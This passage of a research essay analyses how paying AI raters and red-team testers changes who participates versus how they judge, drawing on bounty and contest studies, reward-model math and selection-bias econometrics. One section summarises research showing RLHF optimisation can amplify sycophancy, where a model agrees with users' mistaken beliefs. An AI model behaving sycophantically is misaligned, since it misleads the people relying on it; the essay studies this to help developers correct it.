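| Newcomer | Was going to join anyway but tries harder: behaviour effect | Would otherwise have stayed away: selection effect |

The veteran group includes people who had lost interest years earlier, so the higher reward may have brought some of them back. In the newcomer group, steady recruitment doesn't show whether the mix of people changed. If 20 people joined each month both before and after the reward rose, they may have been the same sort of people, who worked harder because more money was at stake. Or three experts may have joined for the money while, by chance, three fewer casual users reported a bug.

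Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the reward may have attracted more skilled or experienced people, made newcomers work harder, or drawn experts from rival companies' programmes. They cannot separate these explanations because they have no data on newcomers' backgrounds or their work elsewhere. Their split between veterans and newcomers shows that both groups mattered, but it doesn't measure either the behaviour effect or the selection effect.

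They do offer a plausible account of who responds. "Professional" researchers treat bug hunting as a serious source of income and go where the pay is best. "Incidental" researchers come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make the report worth writing, so larger rewards hardly affect them. This fits the steady number of newcomers and the few very productive researchers, but the two types were inferred from the results, without asking anyone about their motives.

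### What carries over to AI testing

Some of this should apply to AI bounties, which also pay for results, let outsiders choose whether to take part, and depend on a few skilled people for the most serious findings. I expect a larger reward for one kind of AI failure to attract effort towards it, as larger rewards did at Google.

The balance between the two effects may be different for a new AI bounty, though. Google had been running its programme for more than a decade and had many veterans who could respond. A new bounty has few, so much more would depend on who joins.

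Deciding what counts as a finding is also harder with AI systems than with ordinary software, where engineers can usually reproduce a bug and check that a fix works. An AI system may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next time, and reviewers may disagree about whether the answer was dangerous. Testers then have a reason to learn which answers the reviewers consider dangerous, much as raters have a reason to learn staff's views when their pay depends on agreeing with them.

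The Google results also come from people who worked mostly without today's AI tools. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 AI-written "slop" reports flooded bug bounty programmes, sometimes overwhelming reviewers. Before that, writing a convincing report took time, which discouraged people with nothing to report. Now that a chatbot can write one in seconds, a bigger bounty may attract many more worthless claims for each real failure reported.

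### Contests with one winner

Many AI tests offer a prize for the best entry or, like OpenAI's biosafety bounty, for the first success. Most entrants earn nothing, so they have to consider who else is competing.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, tested this on Taskcn, a Chinese website where customers post tasks and users compete to complete them. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, and randomly set the prize at 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). Each task had one winner. In two-thirds of the translation tasks, the researchers posed as a user and submitted an excellent translation early, where other users could see it.

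The higher prize attracted about ten more entries per translation task, but seven of the ten were machine translations or copies. The other three were valid, and the average quality of valid translations rose by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. The best translation for each task improved by 0.29 points, although the evidence for that was weaker.

Many users entered several tasks, so Liu and colleagues could compare the same person's work at different prizes. The higher prize made essentially no difference, with an estimate of −0.03 points for valid translations. They conclude that larger prizes improved quality by attracting better translators, not by making each translator do better work. Tasks with the higher prize also tended to attract people who had won more on the site before the experiment, which offers some support for this conclusion.

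This is good evidence of a selection effect on average quality. The standard error on the −0.03 is 0.13, so it is very unlikely that the same people improved by 0.33. For the best translation, the estimate is also −0.03, but the standard error is 0.26, so the same people could have improved by the full 0.29 points or not at all. The best translation is the closest equivalent to the worst failure in an AI test, which matters most to a tester's employer, so the experiment is least informative about the most important measure.

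The early translation reduced the number of valid entries from other users by about 1.3 per task and lowered the average quality of valid entries by 0.62 points. Liu and colleagues emphasise that strong users stayed away. In tasks with a 300-yuan prize, the typical entrant had previously won less when a good translation was already visible.

But comparing each person's work across tasks shows a fall of 0.61 points, almost as large as the overall fall. People who did enter these tasks seem to have done worse work on them than on others, perhaps because they thought they had little chance of winning. So the missing experts may explain less of the drop in quality than the paper's emphasis on them suggests.

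A public leaderboard could discourage strong testers in the same way. If a contest pays only for the most serious failure, everyone who sees an impressive early entry can infer that the prize has probably gone. The organiser could keep entries secret until the deadline, or pay for each new kind of failure. Paying for each new kind gives testers who see an early success a reason to look for different failures, which helps the contest cover more kinds.

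*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) analysed 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned competitors at random. Most people performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. In an AI test, adding competitors could therefore lower the average quality of findings while still uncovering a more serious worst problem.

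### A taste for competition

Another contest experiment came closer to separating the two effects. In *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) recruited more than 1,000 programmers through TopCoder, a platform for software contests. Over ten days, they wrote code to choose the contents of a medical kit for NASA's space missions. The programmers worked in online groups of 20, some competing individually and others in teams of five.

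The researchers paired programmers of similar skill and randomly put one of each pair in a "sorted" group. They asked people in that group whether they would rather compete alone or in a team, and gave them what they preferred. The other programmer in each pair got the same arrangement without being asked. Among those competing alone, the sorted programmers worked an average of 14.9 hours and the others 6.6 hours. In teams the gap was smaller, 11.6 hours against 9.0.

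Some groups, chosen at random, also had $1,000 in prizes, and nobody knew when joining whether their group would have them. Any effect of that money is therefore a behaviour effect. *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015), a later paper on the experiment, reports that adding the $1,000 roughly doubled performance in the competitive groups. Matching people to competition by taste had about the same effect. Sorting them by skill improved performance by only about 5%, and its benefits depended on the cash prize.

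If the same is true of AI testers, how much they enjoy the work could matter as much as their ability to do it. A developer who recruits only by technical skill may then overlook people who have weaker credentials but enjoy the contest enough to keep testing for another week.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers asked only the sorted programmers what they wanted, which may have made them feel more committed. Second, all the programmers had already chosen to enter a contest with a separate $1,000 prize for the best entry overall and a visit to a Space Shuttle launch, so the groups without their own prizes were not groups of unpaid volunteers.

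### Who turned up to an AI hacking contest

Contest organisers rarely publish who declined to take part, but Petrov and Volkov (2025) did in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. In March 2025 their organisation, Palisade Research, held a contest with a $7,500 prize pool to find the best performance that current AI agents could achieve on computer security puzzles. That performance is a worst case from a safety point of view.

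| | Invited | Accepted | Came uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI labs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The organisers had expected start-ups to want the publicity, but all nine declined or did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies either had customers already or could prove themselves in other ways. Two entrants had accepted an invitation, and four came without one.

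The highest-placed AI agent, CAI, came from the uninvited start-up. It hardly affected the top score in this contest, since four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The following week, CAI and three of Palisade's own agents entered a larger and harder contest. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges (32%) and Palisade's agents solved 5, 3 and 2, so without CAI the best result among these four agents would have been 8%.

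Part of that gap arose because Palisade had not designed its agents to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. This supports the case for open contests, because outsiders may not share an organiser's blind spots.

We cannot tell from the record what effect the prize money had, because everyone saw the same offer and there was no unpaid version for comparison. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, while one individual spent 17 hours and also solved 19 puzzles in the first contest. The same few thousand dollars would hardly have repaid CAI's developers for their time, but might have been a decent wage for the individual.

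### Does payment drive volunteers away?

Rewards for AI testers vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. Of these, 38 were exercises with human testers, and the other 190 used automated testers. The review lists 12 of the 38 as offering money and two as offering other kinds of reward. Payments ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts. Some organisers paid for results, and some appealed to testers' wish to make AI safer.

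Money might put some volunteers off. Boudreau and Lakhani summarise decades of research in which programmers often say they enjoy solving puzzles, learning new techniques and making something useful to society. A person with those motives may happily spend a weekend testing an AI system as a public service, but lose interest when a company offers $50 for it. The lower turnout under charity rewards in Hsieh and Kocielnik's experiment is weak evidence of the same effect.

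The larger studies show no sign of this. When Google greatly increased its rewards, newcomers kept arriving at about the same rate, including the casual ones who found only a bug or two. On Taskcn, the higher prize attracted more valid entries. However, both studies compare smaller rewards with larger ones. A volunteer who objects to being paid would never have joined either group, so neither study can show what happens when organizers add a prize to a previously unpaid exercise.

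The TopCoder experiment comes a little closer, because some groups had no cash prize of their own. But the programmers learned about the group prizes only after joining, so the experiment measured how hard they worked, not whether money would have kept them from joining. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned volunteer AI testers to be offered payment or no payment and recorded who stayed.

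A prize could also drive volunteers away indirectly. If it attracts professionals, amateurs may decide they have no chance of finding anything first. The Taskcn results make this plausible, as does the finding that most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals. If so, paying everyone a small fixed amount would probably discourage fewer amateurs than a large prize for the winner, even at the same total cost.

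How much the loss matters depends on which volunteers leave. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event removed technical barriers so that novices and even children could take part, and the event drew a wider range of people than most companies' internal teams. Suppose such a crowd finds 12 kinds of failure, two of which are found only by five volunteers who test the system in a minority language. A large prize then attracts 20 specialists, and those five volunteers leave. The specialists may find a much more serious failure than the crowd did, but the number of kinds found falls from 12 to 10 unless they also find new ones. The developer may not realise anything is missing, because nobody is testing in that language any more.

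## Does the cause matter once the labels are in a model or a test score?

Developers usually train a reward model on the prompt, the two answers and the label, without any information about the person who gave the label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a label but is missing from this input "hidden context", such as who the rater is or what mistakes they make. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot mentions these grants less as a result, because the training data don't record income.

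Both effects of pay are hidden context in this sense. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters prefer the more cautious of two answers, and after a pay rise the share is 60%. Twenty-five people may have joined, 20 of whom preferred the cautious answer, making 75 out of 125. Or nobody may have joined, and five of the original raters switched to the cautious answer. Either way, the reward model learns from a share of 60%.

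Most reward models turn such shares into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so r₁ − r₂ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Raising the share from 55% to 60% doubles the reward gap, from 0.20 to 0.41. The same five-point increase from 90% to 95% would raise the gap by only about a third, from 2.20 to 2.94.

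Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that when there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often. Two crowds that give the same shares on every pair then produce the same reward model, whatever the reason for those shares.

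Having the same shares on every pair is a strict condition, though. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer an answer, but raters read only half the pairs and flip a coin for the rest, as in Liu and colleagues' model. The share preferring that answer then falls to 65%, and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Carelessness that is equally common on all pairs shrinks the gaps but leaves the ranking unchanged, while an influx of stricter raters can change the ranking.

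Even so, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Anonymous choices also don't show how strongly people feel. For example, 60% of raters may slightly prefer one answer while 40% strongly prefer the other. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that recording how long people take to choose can recover the average strength of preference. But the method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, and a bonus for accuracy could easily make that assumption false.

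### Which errors average out

Raters' errors cancel out in a large dataset if they are independent and the verdicts average to the share the developer wants to measure. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of randomly drawn raters. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 raters and 0.5 points with 10,000. But the estimate approaches the share among the people the developer recruits from. If higher pay has changed that group, or has moved everyone's verdicts in the same direction, more labels only make the estimate of the new share more precise.

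Errors that are centred on zero but correlated do not bias the average, but they cancel more slowly than independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. For an estimated share of 60%, this raises the standard error from 1.5 to about 7 percentage points.

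*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed mainly because some were consistently severe and others consistently lenient. These differences can average out as long as the mix of people stays the same, but not if a raise attracts more lenient raters.

Differences between raters that average to zero can still shrink the fitted reward gap. Suppose half the raters choose as if the gap were 0 and the other half as if it were 2. The two groups pick the response with the higher average reward 50% and 88% of the time. The overall rate is 69%, so the fitted gap is 0.80, below the average gap of 1.

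### How training can enlarge a small bias

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal version of this process. In that version, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β is the strength of the optimisation. The table applies this formula to a model that originally gives the cautious answer half the time.

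| Optimisation strength (β) | Cautious answers if 55% of raters prefer them | Cautious answers if 60% of raters prefer them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

At a strength of 5, a five-point change in the labels becomes a 15-point change in the model's behavior. The difference is smaller at a strength of 10 because the model usually gives the cautious answer in both cases.

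Shapira and his co-authors studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose a model has one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. If 60% of raters prefer agreement to each of nine corrections, but 99% prefer the tenth correction to agreement, raters choose agreement 54% of the time on average. Yet the agreeing answer's reward is 0.09 lower than the corrections' average, so weak optimisation makes the model agree less. If 54% had preferred agreement in all ten comparisons, the agreeing answer's reward would have been higher than that average. A developer therefore can't tell from the average label whether optimisation will make the model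 more or less sycophantic.

The researchers measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

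This is good evidence that optimisation can enlarge a bias in the reward, but the experiment didn't trace that bias to particular raters or their pay. Shapira and his co-authors also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistake in the prompt.

Other biases grow in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which Gemma 2 and Llama 3, two open models, wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraphs after training on preferences from an uncorrected reward model. Correcting the reward model first largely prevented this. These are individual examples, so they don't show how large the problem is.

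A developer can stop training from making a model more sycophantic without knowing why raters favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was originally. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. To use the same remedy on a bias caused by pay, the developer would first have to find out which behaviour the new labels over-reward.

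### When the harm rate changes but the system doesn't

Safety tests have a similar problem, because the share of answers that raters call harmful depends on the raters' thresholds as well as on the answers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) separate the two with a Rasch model, which comes from educational and psychological testing. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a rater flags a comment equal the comment's hatefulness minus the rater's threshold. Suppose 20% of raters flag each answer in a test. If every rater's threshold falls by 0.5 on this scale, 29% will flag it, and the reported harm rate will rise by almost half even though the system hasn't changed.

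Finer rating scales don't solve this problem. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that some people use only the ends of a scale while others cluster around a few scores. A rise in the average score may mean that answers are more harmful or that the new raters use the scale differently.

The choice of judge can change a safety score a great deal. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied the scoring methods from five safety benchmarks to the same responses from 13 models. On one set of prompts, the five methods scored 97%, 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of responses as unsafe. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank, but one model in the middle moved across nine positions. These scorers were automated and used different definitions of harm, so the differences are probably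 larger than any that a pay rise would cause among human raters following the same instructions.

Comparisons between systems are unreliable if the raters' pay or recruitment changed between rounds. Suppose the original raters flag 10% of an old system's answers and would have flagged 8% of a new system's. The developer raises pay before testing the new system, and the raters working at the new rate flag 12% of its answers. The new system looks worse, although the original raters would have found it safer.

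Having the same people rate both systems in the same round removes most of this problem, because a lenient reviewer is then lenient towards both. For OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw answers from different models side by side, in random order and without the models' names. The size of the difference can still depend on the threshold. In the Rasch example, lowering the threshold by 0.5 raises harm rates from 10% and 20% to about 15% and 29%, which widens the gap from 10 to 14 points. If higher pay makes raters stricter about only one kind of harm, even the ranking of the two systems could change.

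Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared how crowd workers and screened experts judged the same pairs of AI answers. On 2,885 comparisons where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Most of these reversals cancelled out, so the ranking of the six models was the same for both groups. Changing the group still shifted the models' win rates, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points across models, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models over the same range would have an 86% chance of changing. The groups differed in expertise and recruitment, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of pay. It does show that a stable ranking of a few models is weak evidence that the individual labels are interchangeable.

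### Automated judges calibrated on human labels

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge and correct its mistakes with a smaller set of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. Applied to harm, the corrected rate is

(share flagged by the judge + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

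Sensitivity is the share of answers people labelled harmful that the judge also flags, and specificity is the share of answers people labelled harmless that the judge also passes.

Suppose a judge flags 26 out of 100 answers. Human raters call 20 of the 100 harmful, and the judge flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the corrected harm rate is 20%. After a pay rise, the raters call nine more answers harmful, three of which the judge had flagged. Sensitivity falls to 72%, specificity rises to 93%, and the corrected rate becomes 29%. The judge's verdicts are the same as before, so the corrected rate rose only because the human labels changed.

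Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, and their formula works under that assumption. They also prove that it remains unbiased when the calibration and test answers differ in their mix of correct and incorrect cases. The proof doesn't cover a change in what human raters count as correct. Similarly, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) offers a way to reduce a judge's bias towards longer answers or models from its own family, but the judge is still meant to predict which answer a human evaluator would prefer.

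Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one calibration of an LLM judge to compare two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence, if the judge makes different mistakes on each. A developer could calibrate the judge separately for each model, but if the two sets of human labels come from different rounds, a change in pay between rounds can distort the comparison. It's safer to collect both sets from the same raters in the same round.

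Automated judges may also agree with one group of people more than another before any calibration. All three open models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may be because developers trained the models on preferences from paid crowd workers, but Jha couldn't test this explanation without a record of the training data.

### When the remedy depends on the cause

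The cause matters when a developer wants to correct the labels, because reweighting can undo a selection effect but not a behaviour effect, as in the example of careful raters and reward-seekers.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets. They assumed that half the population was more likely than the other half to find a tweet offensive, then created training data in which the more easily offended half supplied only three of every nine labels. They restored the balance by duplicating those three labels. A model trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on balanced data. The results for hate speech, which was rarer, were less clear.

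The simulation was favourable to reweighting because the researchers knew each rater's type, and type accounted for all the systematic differences between raters. With real raters, the recorded traits may explain little. In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in people's ratings of AI harm, or about 7% when the model allowed traits to interact. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, so traits explain a larger share of the disagreement between people. Still, these results give little reason to expect weighting by age or education to undo a selection effect.

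Reweighting old data also requires knowing who gave each label. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, because it contains combined scores without rater identities. A developer who trains on such data can't remove a selection effect later, even if someone discovers which raters caused it.

The cause also affects whether the developer should undo the change. Suppose 62.5% of careful readers would prefer the cautious answer. If raters read only 40% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the cautious answer wins 55% of the time. If a bonus gets them to read 80% of pairs, it wins 60% of the time. Nobody's opinion has changed and the new labels are better, so forcing the share back to 55% would bring back the distortion from random choices.

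If the bonus has instead pushed people towards a verdict they don't believe, the developer may want to remove it, but doing so can also change who stays. Suppose all 100 original raters return to their earlier views once the bonus is gone, and 55 of them prefer the cautious answer. Twenty then leave because the job pays less, including 15 who preferred the cautious answer. Of the 80 who remain, 40 prefer the cautious answer, so the share is 50% and the reward gap is zero. Removing the bonus has eliminated the behaviour effect but introduced a selection effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

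## Which assumptions of the selection model fail for raters and testers?

To choose a remedy, a developer needs separate estimates of the two effects. Chiong and colleagues estimated both for rewarded ads. Applying their model to raters and testers would mean replacing "watched a rewarded ad" with "took the paid job" and "installed the app" with "flagged the answer". But the model relies on facts about mobile games that mostly don't hold for people who judge AI systems, and some of these differences are much harder to correct for than others.

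### People who stay away leave no labels

The 2017 version of the ad study used data from May 2016, in which 31% of showings carried no reward. The median player saw only one ad, so the platform rarely observed the same person both with and without a reward. Still, it recorded clicks and installs in both conditions.

A person who turns down a rating job produces no labels. When pay rises, the developer learns how the new raters judge at high pay, but not how they would have judged at low pay, and it learns nothing about the people who still decline.

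Economists call this problem sample selection. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, worked out a correction and applied it to women's employment, where researchers can see a woman's wage only if she has a job. For raters, his model has two equations:

Takes part = 1 if γ·Pay + X·π₂ + V ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Label = β·Pay + X·π₁ + U, recorded only if the person takes part

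Pay is 1 at the high rate and 0 at the low rate, and X stands for recorded traits. V is a person's hidden eagerness to take part, and U is their hidden strictness. The label here is the share of answers the person flags. The effect of pay on taking part is γ, and the behaviour effect is β, which is the same for everyone in this simple version.

The average recorded label at each rate is then

β·Pay + X·π₁ + E[U | V ≥ −γ·Pay − X·π₂].

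The last term is the average hidden strictness of people eager enough to join. Higher pay lets in people who are less eager, so this term changes with pay, and a regression that omits it can give the wrong β. Heckman's correction estimates the term, usually by assuming that U and V follow normal distributions, and adds it to the regression.

Suppose 20% of the people invited take part at low pay and 30% at high pay. If eagerness is normally distributed, participants are on average 1.40 standard deviations more eager than the average invited person at low pay, and 1.16 at high pay. Suppose also that eager people tend to be lenient, with a correlation of −0.5 between V and U, and that people's flag rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Participants' average flag rate is then 7.0 points below that of the invited population at low pay and 5.8 points below at high pay, so selection alone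 raises the average by 1.2 points. If the recorded average rises by 2 points, the behaviour effect is 0.8 points. If the correlation were zero, the behaviour effect would be the full 2 points.

The two averages are not enough to determine which correlation is right. Assuming a normal distribution adds a little information, but researchers generally also want an instrument, a variable that affects taking part but not the outcome. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) explains that, after a single round of invitations, the version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes is reliable only with such a variable.

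The missing labels can also affect experiments on crowd workers. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centres of cells in images. Those who knew that nobody would check their work scored 7.2% lower on precision. The researchers warn that they measured quality only for people who agreed to work, so differences in who agreed could explain part of that gap.

Studies of opt-in testers sometimes need no correction for selection. If the outcome is the number of failures a person reports, someone who stays away has reported zero, so their outcome isn't missing. A developer who offers two bounties at random can therefore compare total reports per 1,000 people invited. Evaluations of job training do something similar when they count people without jobs as earning nothing. The bounty comparison gives the combined effect of selection and behaviour, which may be all a buyer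 of testing needs, but it doesn't separate the two.

### Pay changes the labels of people who were already there

Chiong and colleagues tried device volume, and later payment per install, as instruments. A developer has a stronger way to change who rates because it can set pay at random, which makes the two invited groups alike before anyone decides whether to join. But pay satisfies the exclusion restriction only if it doesn't affect how people judge.

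Dutz and colleagues had good grounds for that assumption in their Norwegian survey. They checked answers against official records and calculated that the incentives' effect on people's answers lay in a fairly narrow range around zero. But their questions were mostly about facts, and pay could more easily influence a judgment about harm.

Suppose a developer randomly offers 1,000 people a low pay rate and another 1,000 a high one. At the low rate, 200 people (20%) take part, and 80 of them (40%) flag a particular answer. At the high rate, 300 people (30%) take part, and 126 of them (42%) flag it.

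If pay changes nobody's label and drives nobody away, the 200 people who would have joined anyway still supply 80 flags, so the 100 newcomers must supply the other 46, a flag rate of 46%. If pay instead makes the existing raters flag 3 percentage points more often, they supply 86 flags and the newcomers supply 40, a rate of 40% against the existing raters' 43%. The same four numbers fit both cases, so the developer could conclude that the raise attracted either stricter people or more lenient ones.

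A better instrument would bring people in without changing the terms of the work, and reminders might do this. In a survey of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Harris and colleagues compare people who answered the first request with those who answered later ones, then extrapolate to those who never answered. Their estimate of the gap between men's and women's intentions to become entrepreneurs falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

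That correction requires a long extrapolation. About 84% of the time, a student surveyed in a given term never responded. Early and late respondents differed little. Among men, 37.5% of early respondents and 36.3% of late ones planned to become entrepreneurs, and among women, 16.6% and 17.9% did. Harris and colleagues' model passed a check of whether data from the first two requests predicted the answers to later ones, but such a check can't cover people who never replied.

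A rating platform could send reminders about a job while keeping its pay fixed, and give everyone the same test answers to judge. This would show how less eager raters judge, provided that the repeated messages don't annoy people and make them careless. But the results would be a poor guide to the people a raise attracts, because reminders and incentives brought in different sorts of people in Norway.

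### Setting limits without an instrument

David Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to bound the size of a behaviour effect without an instrument. He studied whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. The programme had randomly admitted some applicants and barred others for three years. Only people with jobs had a wage, and the programme also changed who had a job. The same problem arises with raters, where high pay corresponds to admission, taking part to having a job, and the label to the wage.

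Lee's method needs random assignment and monotonicity. In the rating example, monotonicity implies that the 300 people who joined at high pay include about 200 who would have joined at low pay and about 100 newcomers. Nobody can tell which are which, but the calculation can cover the extremes:

- If all 126 people who flagged the answer are existing raters, the existing raters' flag rate is 126/200, or 63%. The behaviour effect is 63 − 40 = +23 points.
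- If all 174 people who passed the answer are existing raters, only 26 existing raters flagged it, a rate of 13%. The behaviour effect is 13 − 40 = −27 points.

The behaviour effect therefore lies between −27 and +23 points. Economists call these limits Lee bounds. They apply to people who would take part at either pay rate, the group for which the behaviour effect is defined here. The two effects add up to 2 points, so the selection effect is 2 points minus the behaviour effect.

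| Behaviour effect | Existing raters' flag rate at high pay | Newcomers' flag rate | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −27 points | 13% | 100% | +29 points |
| 0 | 40% | 46% | +2 points |
| +3 points | 43% | 40% | −1 point |
| +23 points | 63% | 0% | −21 points |

Lee proves that the data and these two assumptions cannot justify narrower limits. A range from −27 to +23 points is of little use to a developer deciding what to do about a 2-point change. It is still narrower than the worst-case range for the effect of pay on all 1,000 people invited at each rate, which runs from −75 to +75 points when every missing label is filled in the most extreme way.

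The range depends heavily on how much turnout changes. If turnout had risen from 29% to 30%, with the same flag rates, the behaviour effect would lie between 0 and +3.4 points. But a raise that barely changes turnout may also be too small to affect how people judge.

Collecting many labels from each person is more promising. The extremes above are so far apart because one yes-or-no label can make a person look completely strict or completely lenient. Suppose everyone judges the same 200 answers, and at high pay 100 people flag 32% of them, 100 flag 42% and 100 flag 52%. The average is still 42%. If the newcomers are the strictest 100, the existing raters average 37%, and if the newcomers are the most lenient 100, the existing raters average 47%. The behaviour effect is now between −3 and +7 points. It could still be positive or negative, but most of the earlier range is ruled out without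 any new assumption about hidden traits.

Lee's own results varied in the same way. After 90 weeks, the bounds on Job Corps' effect on wages ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%, although 54% of people had no recorded wage. By the end of four years, the analysis could reject only effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Worst-case limits ran from −75% to +80%. The narrow range at 90 weeks implies that nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs, but not necessarily that the same sorts of people had them. That precision depends on monotonicity, which may not have held. The programme lowered employment at first and raised it later, so around the crossover it could have kept some people out of work while helping others into it.

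### A higher reward can push people out

In the ad model's first equation, a person takes part once a score passes a threshold. Lee notes that using such a threshold model is equivalent to assuming monotonicity. In the 2017 ad study, this assumption meant that a louder device could make players less willing to watch rewarded ads but could not make anyone more willing.

Money may drive some volunteers away, although no experiment has tested this with AI testers. Even a few departures can make Lee bounds wrong. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, gives an example in which 50% of people would be observed without a treatment, and the treatment causes one in twenty of them (2.5% of the whole population) to no longer be observed. The treatment has no effect on people who would be observed either way, but the Lee bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 and so exclude zero. They miss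 by very little, but someone who took them literally would conclude that the treatment had worked.

Okamoto fixes this by stating how many people might leave. Allowing for 5% widens the bounds in his example to −0.04 to 1.53, which include the true value. For the raters, the same 5% means that at least 190 of the original 200 stay at high pay. If exactly 190 stay, they could account for anywhere from 16 to 126 flags, and the behaviour effect lies between −32 and +26 points.

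This repair assumes that, among people who would take part at the lower reward, those who leave would have judged like those who stay. That is reasonable if people leave because of illness or a scheduling conflict. It is much less reasonable if they leave because they dislike being paid by an AI company, since that attitude could also affect how readily they call its product unsafe. If we assume nothing about how the ten who leave would have labelled, the low-pay flag rate among the 190 who stay could be anywhere from 37% to 42%. This widens the range for the behaviour effect again, to between −34 and +29 points.

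The method may fail completely if there is no limit on how many people would take part at low pay but not at high pay. Lee describes an approach that works without monotonicity, but only if the participation rates in the two groups add up to more than 100%. Here the rates are 20% and 30%, so all 200 participants in the low-pay group might have stayed away at high pay, all 300 in the high-pay group might have stayed away at low pay, and there might be nobody who would take part at both pay levels and whose behaviour could be compared.

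*Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) offers a different fix by letting the direction of the effect depend on recorded traits. It shows that plain monotonicity fails in the Job Corps data. A developer could ask everyone beforehand whether they have tested AI systems for free. If payment reduces turnout among past volunteers and raises it among everyone else, the developer can calculate bounds separately for each group, trimming the unpaid sample for past volunteers and the paid sample for the others. This works only if everyone in a group responds in the same direction, so a past volunteer who needs the money and would take part only if paid would still violate the assumption.

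A hiring rule can also break monotonicity, even when nobody objects to the pay. Suppose a developer always hires the 100 applicants with the best test scores. At low pay 150 people apply, and at high pay another 150 with similar scores join them. About 50 of the original 100 hires then lose their places to newcomers. Since there are 100 raters both times, Lee's method trims nothing and gives a single figure for the behaviour effect, as though no selection had occurred.

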